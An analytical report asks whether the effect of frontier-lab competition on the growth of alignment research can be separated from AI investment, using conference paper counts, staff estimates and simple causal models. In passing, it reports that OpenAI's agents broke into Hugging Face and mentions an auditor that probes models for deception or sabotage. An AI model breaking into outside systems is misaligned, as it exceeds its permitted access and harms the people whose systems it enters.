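# Can the effect of lab competition on alignment research be separated from the growth of AI investment?

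## The question and the four rival explanations

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. It includes training methods, such as those that teach a language model to refuse dangerous requests, and attempts to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. It is part of safety research, which also includes defences against attack, monitoring and tests for dangerous capabilities. Most datasets count only safety research as a whole. Universities and nonprofits do alignment research, as do the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies are called frontier labs, or simply labs.

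By one automated count, the three main machine-learning conferences accepted 9 safety papers in 2019 and 744 in 2025. Over the same years, competition between the labs intensified, investors put far more money into AI, ChatGPT (OpenAI's chatbot, released in November 2022) drew public attention to the technology, and philanthropists increased their grants for safety work. Any or all of these could have caused the growth in safety research. The question is whether the effect of competition can be separated from that of investment.

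Everyday usage blurs lab competition and AI investment, so this report defines them separately. Lab competition is pressure on a frontier AI company from rivals that could overtake it in capability, customers or staff. AI investment is the money and computing power put into AI development, whether or not rivalry prompted it.

### Four chains of events

In the rivalry explanation, competition for customers pushes labs to do alignment work. A company that sells an unreliable model gets complaints and could lose business to a competitor, so it puts people to work on making the model behave. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay sceptical of leaving safety to the market, concedes that OpenAI and Anthropic both have trouble with the trustworthiness of their models, and that once one finds a fix, the other will come under pressure to match it. The labs also compete for researchers. Amodei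 (2026), writing as chief executive of Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that when a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies nearly always take much more interest in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, but his account makes it clear enough how the risk of losing staff to a rival can lead a lab to do alignment work it would otherwise have skipped.

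The money explanation does not depend on competition between labs. On this account, investors expect AI to be profitable, companies and universities hire, and alignment research grows along with the rest of AI, so a monopolist with the same revenue would have hired the same people. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects more than $7 trillion of spending on scaling AI over five years. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a count by The Economist of 29 new independent research companies that raised $23 billion in total. Some money goes to companies that name safety as their aim, including one of the 29, Safe Superintelligence, which has reported funding of $8 billion. These figures do not separate alignment research from ordinary model building, so they show that money was available but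 not how much of it went to alignment.

Attention works through people's choices. A doctoral student who would have studied image recognition tries ChatGPT and decides to study how such models go wrong; her supervisor finds that reviewers have become interested in the subject. Neither a rival nor a bigger budget is strictly necessary. Attention also has triggers of its own. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and in September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about the race. thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes the political analyst David Shor, who found that the importance of AI to American voters then rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year. (It still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, and voters are not researchers.)

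Philanthropy is another possible explanation, because donors who worry about AI pay for research that no customer would buy. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the biggest donor. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates, partly by guesswork, that it gave $400 million in safety grants in 2025 and will give $1 billion in 2026. The research nonprofit FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) credits that money with a significant expansion of its research. China lacks such donors. According to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*, independent safety work there has almost no money because the rules on charities make independent organisations hard to fund, not because there are too few billionaires. Yet the same article describes technical safety research in China as still growing,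 which suggests that philanthropy is not the only possible cause of growth.

The four explanations also overlap. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their stock-market listings. Anthropic has since listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values its seven founders' pledges at $112 billion. That future money can't explain papers from 2025. But Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that established donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz already have much of their wealth tied to AI. If he is right, part of what looks like philanthropy is indirectly AI investment. Investment also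 increases rivalry because, as Mills points out, the labs will have to outpace competitors to earn a profit on all this spending.

### Crowding out and drawing in

Writers on lab competition disagree even on the direction of its effect. On one side, Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that labs under commercial pressure will sacrifice safety for the next product, though he allows that safe AI may bring some profit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also blames competition for a race to the bottom, and infers underinvestment from a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a race model in which each firm devotes a smaller share of its resources to safety as more firms enter.

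On the other side, Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release models gave the labs strong reasons to build better alignment tools. His example is Petri, an automated auditor that tries to draw out deception or sabotage from a model in realistic conversations, which a second model then scores. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses economic theory to conclude that competing firms that build products on a language model generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit, while the company that supplies the model may invest too little. Tsoy considers only lesser failures, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, not catastrophes. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but offers the competition for recruits as a counterweight.

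### Four ideas about cause

A counterfactual is what would have happened if one cause had been different and the rest of the world had responded to the change. For example, if a woman takes the bus to work in 20 minutes and would otherwise cycle there in 35, the bus saves her 15 minutes. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that researchers at competing labs wrote 300 of the 744 safety papers of 2025. Without the competition, many of them would have done similar work at a university or at a single dominant lab. If the total would then have been 650, competition added 94 papers, not 300.

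Counterfactual effects need not add up to 100% either. Suppose a lab releases a model early to beat a rival, and a foundation pays a nonprofit researcher to study it. The resulting paper would not exist if either the race or the grant were missing, so each has an effect of one paper, and together their effects add up to 200% of the output. Asking how much of the growth is due to competition therefore means asking how much smaller the growth would have been without it, not what share of the total belongs to competition.

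A confounder affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so makes them move together. Hot weather, for example, increases both ice cream sales and sunburn in a seaside town, although ice cream doesn't cause sunburn. ChatGPT's success may have been a confounder, drawing rivals into the market and, separately, students into safety research. Competition and the number of safety papers would then have risen together even if neither affected the other.

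Much of the difficulty in separating the effect of competition from that of investment arises because investment can be both a mediator and a confounder. A mediator is something through which a cause works. Cold weather, for example, raises a household's gas bill by making the boiler burn more gas. Someone who compared only days on which the boiler burned the same amount would wrongly conclude that cold weather has no effect on the bill. Investment can be a mediator because a lab that fears a rival raises more money and spends some of it on alignment researchers. An analyst who compares only labs with equal investment will miss this part of competition's effect. Investment can also be a confounder, because cheap capital both helps new rivals start up and funds research. An analyst who ignores investment will then attribute to competition research that resulted from cheap capital.

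A causal effect is identified when the data and stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. If two people stand on a bathroom scale and it reads 150 kilograms, they may weigh 75 each, or 90 and 60. A more accurate scale would not settle it; one of them has to step off, or somebody has to know one of the weights already. The same problem applies to the 735 more papers in 2025 than in 2019. Even if we assume that the effects simply add, competition could account for 600 of them and everything else for 135, or the reverse. Competition could also have crowded out 200 safety papers while money, attention and philanthropy added 935.

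### Amount, share and usefulness

Part of the disagreement over crowding out may arise because people are asking different questions. One is whether competition increased the amount of alignment research, that is, whether it led to more papers, staff and computing power. Another is whether it raised the safety share, meaning safety research as a fraction of all AI research in the same dataset. A third is whether it made the research more useful.

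The amount of alignment work and its share of a lab's research can easily move in opposite directions. Say a lab has 100 researchers, 10 of them on alignment, and pressure from a rival leads it to expand to 400, with 20 on alignment. The amount has doubled, but the share has fallen from 10% to 5%. People who worry about crowding out and people who believe competition draws alignment work in could both cite this lab as evidence. The race model that UChicago News describes concerns the share within each firm, which doesn't determine what happens to the total. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises in a line, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, so a smaller share always means a smaller amount. But the pool has grown in recent years, and the money explanation is about that growth.

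The distinction also helps a little in telling the explanations apart. The conferences accepted about four and a half times as many papers of all kinds in 2025 as in 2019. If safety papers had grown at the same rate, their number would have risen from 9 to about 41. Money that lifted every branch of AI evenly could explain a rise of that size, but it could not explain why safety's share of papers rose from 0.3% to 6.1%. The increase in share may have come from competition, attention, philanthropy, or money that for some reason favoured safety.

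Competition could make alignment research less useful even if the number of papers grew every year. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a race to highly capable AI would undermine the prospects of technical safety research being effective. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, whereas current models give them much more to learn from. If competition brought capable models sooner, it gave researchers better models to study but less time to study them. Weighing these effects requires judging which results will hold for systems that do not exist yet, and that cannot be judged from counts of papers or staff. The rest of this report therefore considers the amount and share of alignment research, not its usefulness.

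### Why the answer matters

Proposals to slow the race now come from inside the labs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Amodei wants companies and governments to pace capabilities development so that alignment work can catch up. Anyone adopting such a plan needs to know whether alignment work would shrink if the race slowed. This is plausible because the labs house much of that work. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* observed some years ago that two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, then the two biggest developers of AI capabilities.

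Much depends on how the race slows. Felstead proposes that labs cooperate on safety under clearer antitrust rules, testing one another's models and pooling computing power, which might replace any safety work that rivalry had prompted. Other plans set the amount of safety work directly. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a minimum share of computing power for transparent safety research. In Gan's model, a lab can free computing power for safety by serving its customers less, without delaying any new capability, so more safety work and a slower race are separate choices. If a minimum share were required, it would matter less how much safety work competition alone would have produced.

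A financial crash is the opposite case, because nobody designs a replacement. Chen asks what would happen if the frontier labs lost, say, 80% of their value within two years, and how exposed the funders of safety research are. One of his commentators wonders whether the funding would matter much less in such a world. Rivalry might well ease after a crash, but investment and donors' fortunes would fall too. Alignment research could then shrink sharply even if competition had never increased it.

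## What the counts of alignment research measure

No public dataset counts alignment research alone. The nearest substitutes are counts of safety papers at machine-learning conferences, which grew by roughly 110% a year, safety articles across the scientific literature (33%), and people at safety organisations (26%). Because these rates differ so much, anyone estimating how much of the growth competition caused has to specify which count they are using.

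### Papers at three conferences

The figure of 744 safety papers in 2025 comes from a classification, released in 2026, of the 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS have accepted since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety.

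| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The last row is incomplete because NeurIPS 2026 has not yet taken place, so 2025 is the latest year with a usable total. The 2026 share of safety papers is fairer to compare with earlier years than the 2026 total, because that share is similar at all three conferences.

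Of these safety papers, 55% are alignment research in the narrow sense: 657 on interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), 457 on alignment training, and 164 on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems on tasks they can't easily check). Most of the rest concern attacks on models and defences against them. Adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to fool a model, was the largest topic in 2020–2022, but interpretability overtook it in 2023. Alignment research may therefore have grown somewhat faster than the total number of safety papers.

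The dataset omits workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety work. It contains only nine papers on control, the study of how to keep a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned, although at least one organisation, Redwood Research, specialises in the subject. The omission can also distort the trend. If a researcher posted her results on a forum in 2020 and submits them to NeurIPS in 2025, the count goes up even though she is doing no more research.

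The starting figure is also very small. If the model missed another nine safety papers from 2019, the growth to 2025 would be 41-fold instead of 83-fold. It plausibly missed some, because the class covers frontier systems and misalignment, and few papers in 2019 described their subject in those terms.

### Articles across the scientific literature

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, searches far more widely. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 English-language articles on AI safety released between 2018 and 2023, about 2% of all AI research. The yearly number grew by 312% over the period, to about 4.1 times its 2018 level.

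The total is so large because the definition is broad. ETO counts any research directly concerned with making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This covers alignment, but also explainability, biased data, human-computer interaction and robustness to noise, so a paper on getting a car's pedestrian detector to work in fog would probably qualify. The ten companies with the most safety articles in ETO's current table include Robert Bosch, the German engineering company, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

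To apply the definition to so many articles, ETO's staff first labelled a sample by hand. They then wrote rough rules, such as keyword searches, and kept those that were right about at least 74% of the articles they flagged as safety research. These rules labelled a much larger set of articles, which was used to train a classifier. ETO mentions year of publication as one of the clues it uses in such rules. If the rules treated later articles as more likely to concern safety, some of the measured growth could come from the method, though it is unclear how much, if any.

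ETO's *Documentation* warns that the figures are estimates and leave out research that isn't public, which matters especially for company work. Recent years are also incomplete. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which uses ETO's data for AI research as a whole, attributes this to a lag in the underlying sources. The lag probably makes recent growth look slower than it was, but it should affect the safety share less, since safety articles and other AI articles both arrive late.

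ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* moved the window forward to 2019–2024 but gave no new headline total for safety, though one can be calculated from the country tables. American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles, 21% of the total by ETO's count, which implies about 56,000 in all. The same calculation from ETO's table for AI research gives about 1.85 million articles, so safety's share was about 3%. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* had estimated 30,000 safety articles for 2017–2022, about 2.5% of the 1.2 million AI articles in ETO's *The state of global AI research*. The share seems to have risen slowly between the two periods.

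Joining these editions into one series would be unwise. In the 2018–2023 edition, 30% of the 45,000 safety articles, or about 13,500, had American authors. The 2019–2024 edition dropped 2018 and added 2024, when American output was almost certainly higher than in 2018, yet the American total fell to 11,829. This is probably because ETO had improved its records of authors' affiliations in the meantime.

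In the latest edition, safety articles rose by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India between 2019 and 2024. The American increase was the smallest among the ten leading countries, even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American. This is weak evidence against an effect of competition, because the United States already published far more of these articles in 2019, and researchers in other countries can study models that competition between American companies brought to market.

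### People at safety organisations

The third series counts staff in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates about 600 technical staff in 2025, compared with about 300 in his 2022 estimate. Doubling in three years means growing 26% a year. McAleese also fitted an exponential curve to the years 2010 to 2025, which gives annual growth of 21%.

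McAleese listed 70 technical organisations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then made what he calls an intuitive guess at each one's staff numbers. By his estimate, the 67 still active in 2025 had 604 staff in total. For earlier years, he assumed that each organisation had always been its present size, so Google DeepMind has 30 technical safety staff in the dataset for every year since its founding in 2010. When a commenter objected that the resulting total for 2015 was too high, he agreed and said this assumption was the reason.

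The yearly series assumes that each organisation's size never changes, so all its growth comes from new organisations. OpenAI contributes a constant 15 people, Google DeepMind 30 and Anthropic 40. The series therefore cannot show a lab expanding its alignment team because it feared a rival. The organisations in McAleese's table that were active in 2022 add up to 386 staff for that year, compared with the 300 he estimated at the time. Starting from 386, growth since then has been only 16% a year.

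The total number of researchers is uncertain too. One commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people. Another noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and estimated that the present total might be 50–100% too low, which would mean 900 to 1,200 people. The list also leaves out people who do safety research at organisations not known for it, such as a university researcher who divides her time between improving language models and aligning them.

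### Why the growth rates disagree

Part of the gap arises because the counts cover different periods. ETO's headline figure stops in 2023, just before the number of safety papers at the conferences more than tripled in a year. But the conference count already grew 83% a year between 2019 and 2023, so most of the gap must have other causes.

Definitions explain much of the rest, as a fourth count shows. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses keywords to find papers on responsible AI, which includes privacy, fairness and transparency as well as safety. The count covers six conferences, including ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It rose from 329 papers in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025, an average of 29% a year.

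| Series | Period | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers at three conferences | 2019–2025 | 83-fold | 109% |
| The same papers, from a later start | 2022–2025 | 15.5-fold | 149% |
| ETO's safety articles | 2018–2023 | 4.1-fold | 33% |
| Stanford HAI's responsible-AI papers | 2019–2025 | 4.6-fold | 29% |
| McAleese's technical staff | 2022–2025 | 2-fold | 26% |

The yearly rates assume steady growth. For the first row, the sixth root of 83 is about 2.09, so the number of papers slightly more than doubled each year on average.

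Two counts of similar size at overlapping conferences can show very different growth. Stanford HAI found 641 papers on security and safety in 2025, 23% more than the year before. The language-model classification found 744, an increase of 101%. A keyword search includes older work on topics such as robustness, so it starts from a higher base. The language-model classification uses a narrower category that emphasizes frontier systems, which started close to zero and could multiply quickly.

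Differences in definition are less likely to explain why papers grew faster than staff. From 2022 to 2025, the number of conference papers rose 15.5-fold while staff at safety organisations doubled. Those staff would have had to become nearly eight times as productive to account for the increase. More likely, most of the new papers came from people not included in the headcount.

### Who wrote the papers

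The conference data support that explanation. The compilers searched the first pages and acknowledgments of the safety papers for names on a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to at least one of these groups. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text the compilers could retrieve had one. The number of linked papers rose 30-fold, but their share fell from 56% to 16%.

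These figures are lower bounds, because the search can only find organisations that are on the list and can miss a credit deep in an appendix. The compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure to about 167 papers, or 17%. For the proportion to have stayed at its 2019 level, 530 papers would have needed a link, so the search would have had to miss 380. Nine papers are a poor baseline, but even if only 3 of the 9 had been linked, the proportion would still have halved.

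Of the 945 additional papers in this comparison, 800 had no detected link to the listed organisations. Their authors were mostly outside the organisations people usually associate with the safety field. The list includes the frontier labs, so this result also limits how many of the papers the labs could have written.

Few of the papers acknowledge philanthropic funding. Coefficient Giving appears in the acknowledgments of 120 of the roughly 2,300 papers from all years, about 5%, and the next most frequent donor appears in 10. A grant can also have effects that no acknowledgment records, for example by paying for the summer programme where a student first became interested in alignment.

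Competition could still have affected the other 800 papers, because affiliations don't show why researchers chose their subject. A professor with no connection to any lab may have changed subject because the labs' rivalry gave all her students access to a chatbot.

### Field size and safety share

The number of safety papers equals the number of accepted papers multiplied by the safety share. From 2019 to 2025, accepted papers grew 4.5-fold and the safety share grew 18-fold. Multiplying the unrounded figures gives the 83-fold increase in safety papers.

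The number of the 735 additional papers attributed to each factor depends on which factor is assumed to change first. If the field grows first, with the share still at its 2019 level, the 2025 total would be 41 papers, and growth would account for 32 of the 735, or 4%. If the share rises first, conferences of the 2019 size would have accepted 164 safety papers at the 2025 share, which leaves 580, or 79%, for growth.

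Logarithms avoid the problem because they turn multiplication into addition. With base-2 logarithms, this amounts to counting doublings:

- Safety papers grew 83-fold, which is 6.37 doublings.
- Accepted papers grew 4.5-fold, which is 2.18 doublings.
- The safety share grew 18-fold, which is 4.19 doublings.

The growth of the field therefore accounts for 2.18 of the 6.37 doublings in safety papers, or 34%, and the rising share accounts for the other 66%. Starting in 2022 avoids the base of only nine papers and gives almost the same result. Safety papers doubled 3.95 times from that year, with 1.29 doublings (33%) coming from the growth of the field and 2.66 from the rising share.

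The split varies more over single years. Field size accounts for 23% of the growth from 2023 to 2024, when the share rose fastest, and 46% of the growth the following year.

Other datasets give quite different answers. In ETO's figures for 2017–2022, AI research grew by 121% and safety research by 315%, so the growth of the field accounts for about 56% of the growth in safety research. Stanford HAI found that responsible AI had stayed at about 8% of papers at the general conferences since 2019, which would mean that the field's growth explains nearly all the growth in responsible AI papers. Safety staff may even have become a smaller share of AI researchers. A commenter on McAleese's estimates thought that the number of capabilities researchers, who work on making AI more powerful, was growing by 30–40% a year, faster than the number of safety staff.

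The relative growth of safety research also depends on the comparison group. ETO reports that research on large language models grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024, or almost 10-fold, while safety research grew roughly fourfold in the earlier periods ETO measured. Safety research could therefore be growing as a share of AI research while shrinking relative to research on language models, the systems the labs compete to build.

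### Why the split says little about causes

Investment and competition can each affect both the size of the field and alignment's share of it, so there is no good reason to credit investment with the third of the growth that came from field size and competition with the two thirds that came from the rising share.

Investment can raise alignment's share of AI research. A company with plenty of capital can afford an interpretability team whose work won't help sales for years, and a university with more computing power can let students study large models that they couldn't study before. Competition can also enlarge the whole field, because when labs bid against one another for machine-learning researchers, salaries rise and more students enter the subject. Most of those students go on to write about topics other than safety.

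The table's yearly counts, 83-fold growth and split of one third to two thirds are consistent with very different effects of competition. If competition produced two of the doublings in accepted papers and had no effect on the safety share, then without it there would have been 186 safety papers in 2025, a quarter of the actual 744. If it instead produced three of the doublings in the share and none of those in accepted papers, there would have been 93. If it affected neither, there would still have been 744. If it crowded out safety work and halved the share, there would have been 1,488 without it.

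## How competition, investment and alignment research affect one another

The possible causes of the growth in alignment research also affect one another. A causal diagram shows these effects as arrows. An arrow from competition to investment, for example, means that investment would have been different if competition had been stronger or weaker. Leaving out that arrow would mean that competition affects investment only through something else in the diagram, or not at all.

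### From competition to investment

Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI is an unusually well-documented case of rivalry raising investment. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates. Confino (2024) reports that Scott feared the company was far behind in AI, and Quartz quotes him estimating that it trailed its competitors by "multiple years" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella replied that the email explained "why I want us to do this" and copied in the chief financial officer (Nadella and Scott, *Thoughts on OpenAI*, 2019). Microsoft invested $1 billion the following month.

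Executives rarely leave such a clear record of their motives. Still, Nadella's wording suggests he already wanted the deal. Microsoft might have invested in AI even without a rival ahead of it, because it expected a profit. The emails are a good reason to draw an arrow from competition to investment, but they don't show how much of the $1 billion was due to rivalry.

### From investment to alignment research

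Investment pays for alignment researchers' salaries and computing power. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. In 2025, roughly half of OpenAI's computing power went to research and training, and the rest went to running models for customers.

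Epoch AI gives no figure for safety research. If OpenAI had given it 1% of the computing power for research and training, that would have come to about 8,700 chips by the end of 2025, or more than 8% of everything the company had used two years earlier. Even a small share of a fast-growing computing budget can support a lot more alignment research.

Alignment researchers also need models to study. In 2022 OpenAI's alignment team released InstructGPT, a version of the company's language model GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), this further training used less than 2% as much computing power and data as the original training. The alignment work needed so little only because it built on GPT-3, whose training had already been funded.

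Some of the money also reaches researchers outside the labs. According to Felstead, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, supports independent research through an AI Safety Fund.

### From competition to alignment research directly

Competition can change the amount of alignment research even if a lab's budget stays the same. When a rival is about to release a better model, a manager may move engineers from alignment to product work. Outsiders have little evidence of how often this happens. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, reports that Dario Amodei admits Anthropic struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure, but this doesn't show how many people, if any, were moved off alignment research.

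Epoch AI estimates that research and training took a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 than in 2024, as customers used more of it. This is only weak evidence that competition draws computing power away from research, because OpenAI would have needed more chips for its customers even without a rival. Its total computing power also more than quadrupled between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, so research almost certainly had more than before, despite its smaller share.

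Alignment work can also make a product worse. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including French-to-English translation. The researchers called this an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data into the new training. OpenAI noted that developers are less likely to adopt alignment techniques that make models worse at tasks people care about. A lab whose customers can easily switch to a rival has more reason than a monopolist to avoid such techniques, but also more reason to pay researchers to reduce the tax.

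Alignment can also help a lab win customers. People hired by Ouyang and colleagues to compare answers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's to GPT-3's 85% of the time. On the whole, they also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credits Anthropic's focus on safety with helping it win large corporate customers. Rinehart adds that labs can now measure their progress on alignment. He quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment at Anthropic, describing scores from the Petri auditor as the first alignment metric the lab could steadily improve. But a monopolist could use such scores too, and Rinehart does not estimate how much alignment work labs would have done without rivals.

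The direct arrow therefore combines two opposing effects. If, for example, product demands take away 5 units of alignment work and the rewards for reliability add 2, the net direct effect is −3. Nobody has measured either number, so the sign of the net effect is uncertain.

### From attention to everything else

Public attention can raise investment even without rivalry between labs. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has around one billion users and that Anthropic has moved to secure more computing power because demand for its models is growing rapidly. Some of those users presumably first tried a chatbot out of curiosity, and a monopolist would also have needed more chips to serve them.

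Attention can also bring in researchers. Most of the additional safety papers had no detected link to the established safety groups. This would be expected if ChatGPT drew newcomers to the subject, but better access to models or new university funding could have had the same result.

Attention to AI plausibly increased philanthropic funding for safety research, but this effect is harder to document. Coefficient Giving was already funding safety research before ChatGPT, so attention could explain only the later growth in its grants, and donors' AI wealth may account for some of that growth.

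### Arrows that run backwards

Alignment research also helped create the competition between labs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind presented a method for training AI systems to pursue goals that are hard to write down as a formula, partly as a response to concerns about misalignment. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one in which the system had behaved better. A second program learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward that the system learned to maximise. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

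Ouyang and colleagues used the same idea on GPT-3. Their contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request. The team trained a reward model on the rankings, then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI called the resulting model, InstructGPT, the first application of its alignment research to its product. That November, OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, which it had trained with the same methods but slightly different data collection.

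People who work on alignment disagree about how much of ChatGPT's popularity came from training on human feedback. InstructGPT had been the default on OpenAI's service for developers since January 2022 and had caused far less excitement, but ChatGPT was free and anyone could talk to it. Perhaps a model trained only on examples of good conversations would have been nearly as popular. Other companies would probably have adopted human feedback once its commercial value became obvious, so the alignment researchers may have brought forward, by months or years, a race that would have happened anyway.

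Anthropic's founding is another case. Amodei, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, was OpenAI's vice president of research before leaving to start the company. Fortune (2025) attributes his departure to differences over AI safety, and Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that its founders expected AI to have an enormous impact and weren't confident that it would go well. There were other reasons too. To Vima mentions personal wounds and disputes about power and credit, and Business Today (2026) quotes Amodei on the futility of arguing with people whose vision you don't share and whom you don't trust. He and his colleagues might have left anyway, but the disagreement about safety at least contributed to the creation of a major rival to OpenAI. In Epoch AI's estimates, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind used more computing power than Anthropic by the end of 2025.

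Concern about safety may also have delayed the race. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot in 2022 and held it back for fear of starting an arms race, a decision he calls "very commercially expensive". Amodei is an interested party and gave this account more than three years later, but if it is accurate, Anthropic delayed competition before adding to it.

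Competition can appear to increase alignment research when it doesn't, if earlier alignment research increased both. Suppose that every 10 units of early alignment work led to 6 more units of competition in 2025 and, because the early researchers trained successors, 5 more units of alignment work that year. If nothing else changed, early alignment work would be a confounder, and alignment work in 2025 would rise by 0.83 units for every unit of competition even if competition had no effect on it.

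### Total and direct effects

Two equations are enough to describe the main arrows, leaving out those that run backwards:

investment = m × competition + attention

alignment work = d × competition + e × investment + attention

Competition, investment, attention and alignment work are all measured in points on an invented scale. When competition rises by one point, investment rises by m points. Each point of investment adds e points of alignment work. If investment stays the same, each point of competition changes alignment work by d points, which can be positive or negative. Attention appears in both equations because it attracts investors and brings donors and researchers to alignment. It has a weight of one in each to keep the arithmetic simple.

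The direct effect of competition is what it changes in alignment research when investment is held fixed, which is d. The total effect also includes what competition changes by raising investment. To find it, replace investment in the second equation with the right-hand side of the first:

alignment work = (d + e × m) × competition + (1 + e) × attention

The total effect is therefore d + e × m.

Suppose d = −0.3, e = 0.5 and m = 1.2, and competition rises by 10 points. Alignment work falls by 3 points because the labs move people and chips to products. But investment rises by 12 points, which adds 6 points of alignment work, so alignment work ends up 3 points higher than before. The direct effect is −0.3 and the total effect is +0.3.

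With these numbers, both sides of the dispute about crowding out can be right, because they are describing different effects. An employee who sees colleagues leave the alignment team for a product launch can be right that competition takes resources from alignment, even if an outsider who counts alignment papers is also right that competition led to more of them.

Felstead and Rinehart still disagree about whether d is negative or positive, because Felstead fears a race to the bottom and Rinehart expects better alignment tools. The equations can't determine the sign of d.

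The total effect also depends on the other two numbers. If m were 0.6 instead of 1.2, competition would remove 3 points of alignment work and add 3 through investment. Someone who looked only at the amount of alignment work would see no effect, even though competition had changed both the labs' budgets and how they spent them. If m were 0.4, the total effect would be negative.

### Why controlling for investment can mislead

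Controlling for investment means comparing only years, or labs, with equal investment. As with the gas bill, this hides any effect that works through investment, so at best it gives the direct effect. In the example, an analyst who controlled for investment perfectly would find a direct effect of −0.3 and might report that competition reduces alignment research, when overall it increases it.

The comparison can get even the direct effect wrong if nobody has measured attention. Take two years with the same investment, and keep the values of d, e and m from the example:

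| | Year A | Year B |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 10 | 0 |
| Attention | 0 | 12 |
| Investment | 12 | 12 |
| Alignment work | 3 | 18 |

In year A, 10 points of competition brought in all the investment. In year B there was no competition, and 12 points of attention brought in the same amount. The attention also added 12 points of alignment work by attracting donors and researchers. An analyst who doesn't know about the attention sees equal investment in both years but 15 fewer points of alignment work in year A, so she attributes the whole difference to competition. She estimates a direct effect of −1.5 points of alignment work per point of competition, which is five times the true size.

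This problem arises even if attention and competition are unrelated across all years. Both attract investment, so among years with the same investment, those with less competition tend to have more attention.

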